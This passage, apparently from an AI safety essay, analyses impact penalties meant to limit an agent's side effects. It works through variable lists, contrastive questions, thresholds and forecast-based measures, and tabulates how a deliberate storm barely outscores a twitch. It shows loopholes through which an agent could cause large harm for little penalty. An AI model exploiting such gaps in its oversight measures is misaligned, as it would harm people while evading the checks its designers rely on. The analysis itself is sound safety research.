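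The designers could choose a fixed set of variables and keep it as the agent's model becomes more detailed. Halpern mentions work on software errors in which the program's specification determines the variables. A list containing the vase, the carpet and the cat stays the same length however many atoms the agent knows about. But impact penalties were meant to work without a list of everything that matters, and according to Arbital, such a list is likely to fail once the agent can affect things nobody thought of. The designers also need a way to find each listed item in the agent's new model. In Arbital's example, a measure based on the movement of atoms would return zero once the agent decided that there are only quarks. Even a good list leaves some counterfactuals undetermined.

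If impact is measured by how far things move instead of how many things move, moving a vase counts as a larger impact than disturbing the air around it. This measure stops working once small differences grow. Any movement today may completely rearrange the weather within a year, so deliberately causing a hurricane would add little to the measured impact of a small movement.

Contrastive questions help to some extent. If we ask whether the vase is broken rather than whole, it doesn't matter that the agent has shifted every atom in it. For the weather, suppose the model asks whether a storm hits each of 1,000 towns on a certain day next year. Each town has a 1% chance of a storm, and any action other than the default redraws the weather at random. With a weight of 1 for each town, the expected but-for penalties are:

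| Action | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| default | no difference | 0 |
| a twitch | $1000\times 2\times 0.01\times 0.99$ | 19.8 |
| sending a storm to one town | $999\times 2\times 0.01\times 0.99+0.99$ | 20.8 |

The agent's penalty still differs between the deliberate storm and the twitch, but only by about a twentieth of the penalty for doing anything at all. To get any useful work out of the agent, the designer would have to lower the weight of the whole penalty, which would leave only a very small penalty for the deliberate storm.

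Thresholds and smaller weights have a similar problem. Ignoring every variable with less than a 2% chance of changing would remove the penalty for the twitch, but also for a poison that kills 1% of a town's people at random. Giving the weather a small weight instead would reduce the penalty for both the twitch and the deliberate storm.

Another proposal in Arbital is to count only foreseeable effects. A twitch leaves each town's storm forecast at 1%, so it counts as no impact, while the deliberate storm raises one town's forecast from 1% to 100%. Arbital objects that this might allow the agent to release poisons as long as it did not know whom they would hurt. Adding up the changes in everyone's risk would answer that objection. If a poison kills one person at random in a town of a million, each person's risk rises by one in a million, and the total is one expected death.

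But comparing forecasts does not solve the original problem. If the cat is certain to leap, the forecast for the vase is the same whether or not the robot swings its arm, so the robot receives no penalty. The designer would need to compare forecasts for the weather but search for actual causes of the broken vase, and to decide in advance which method to use for each variable.
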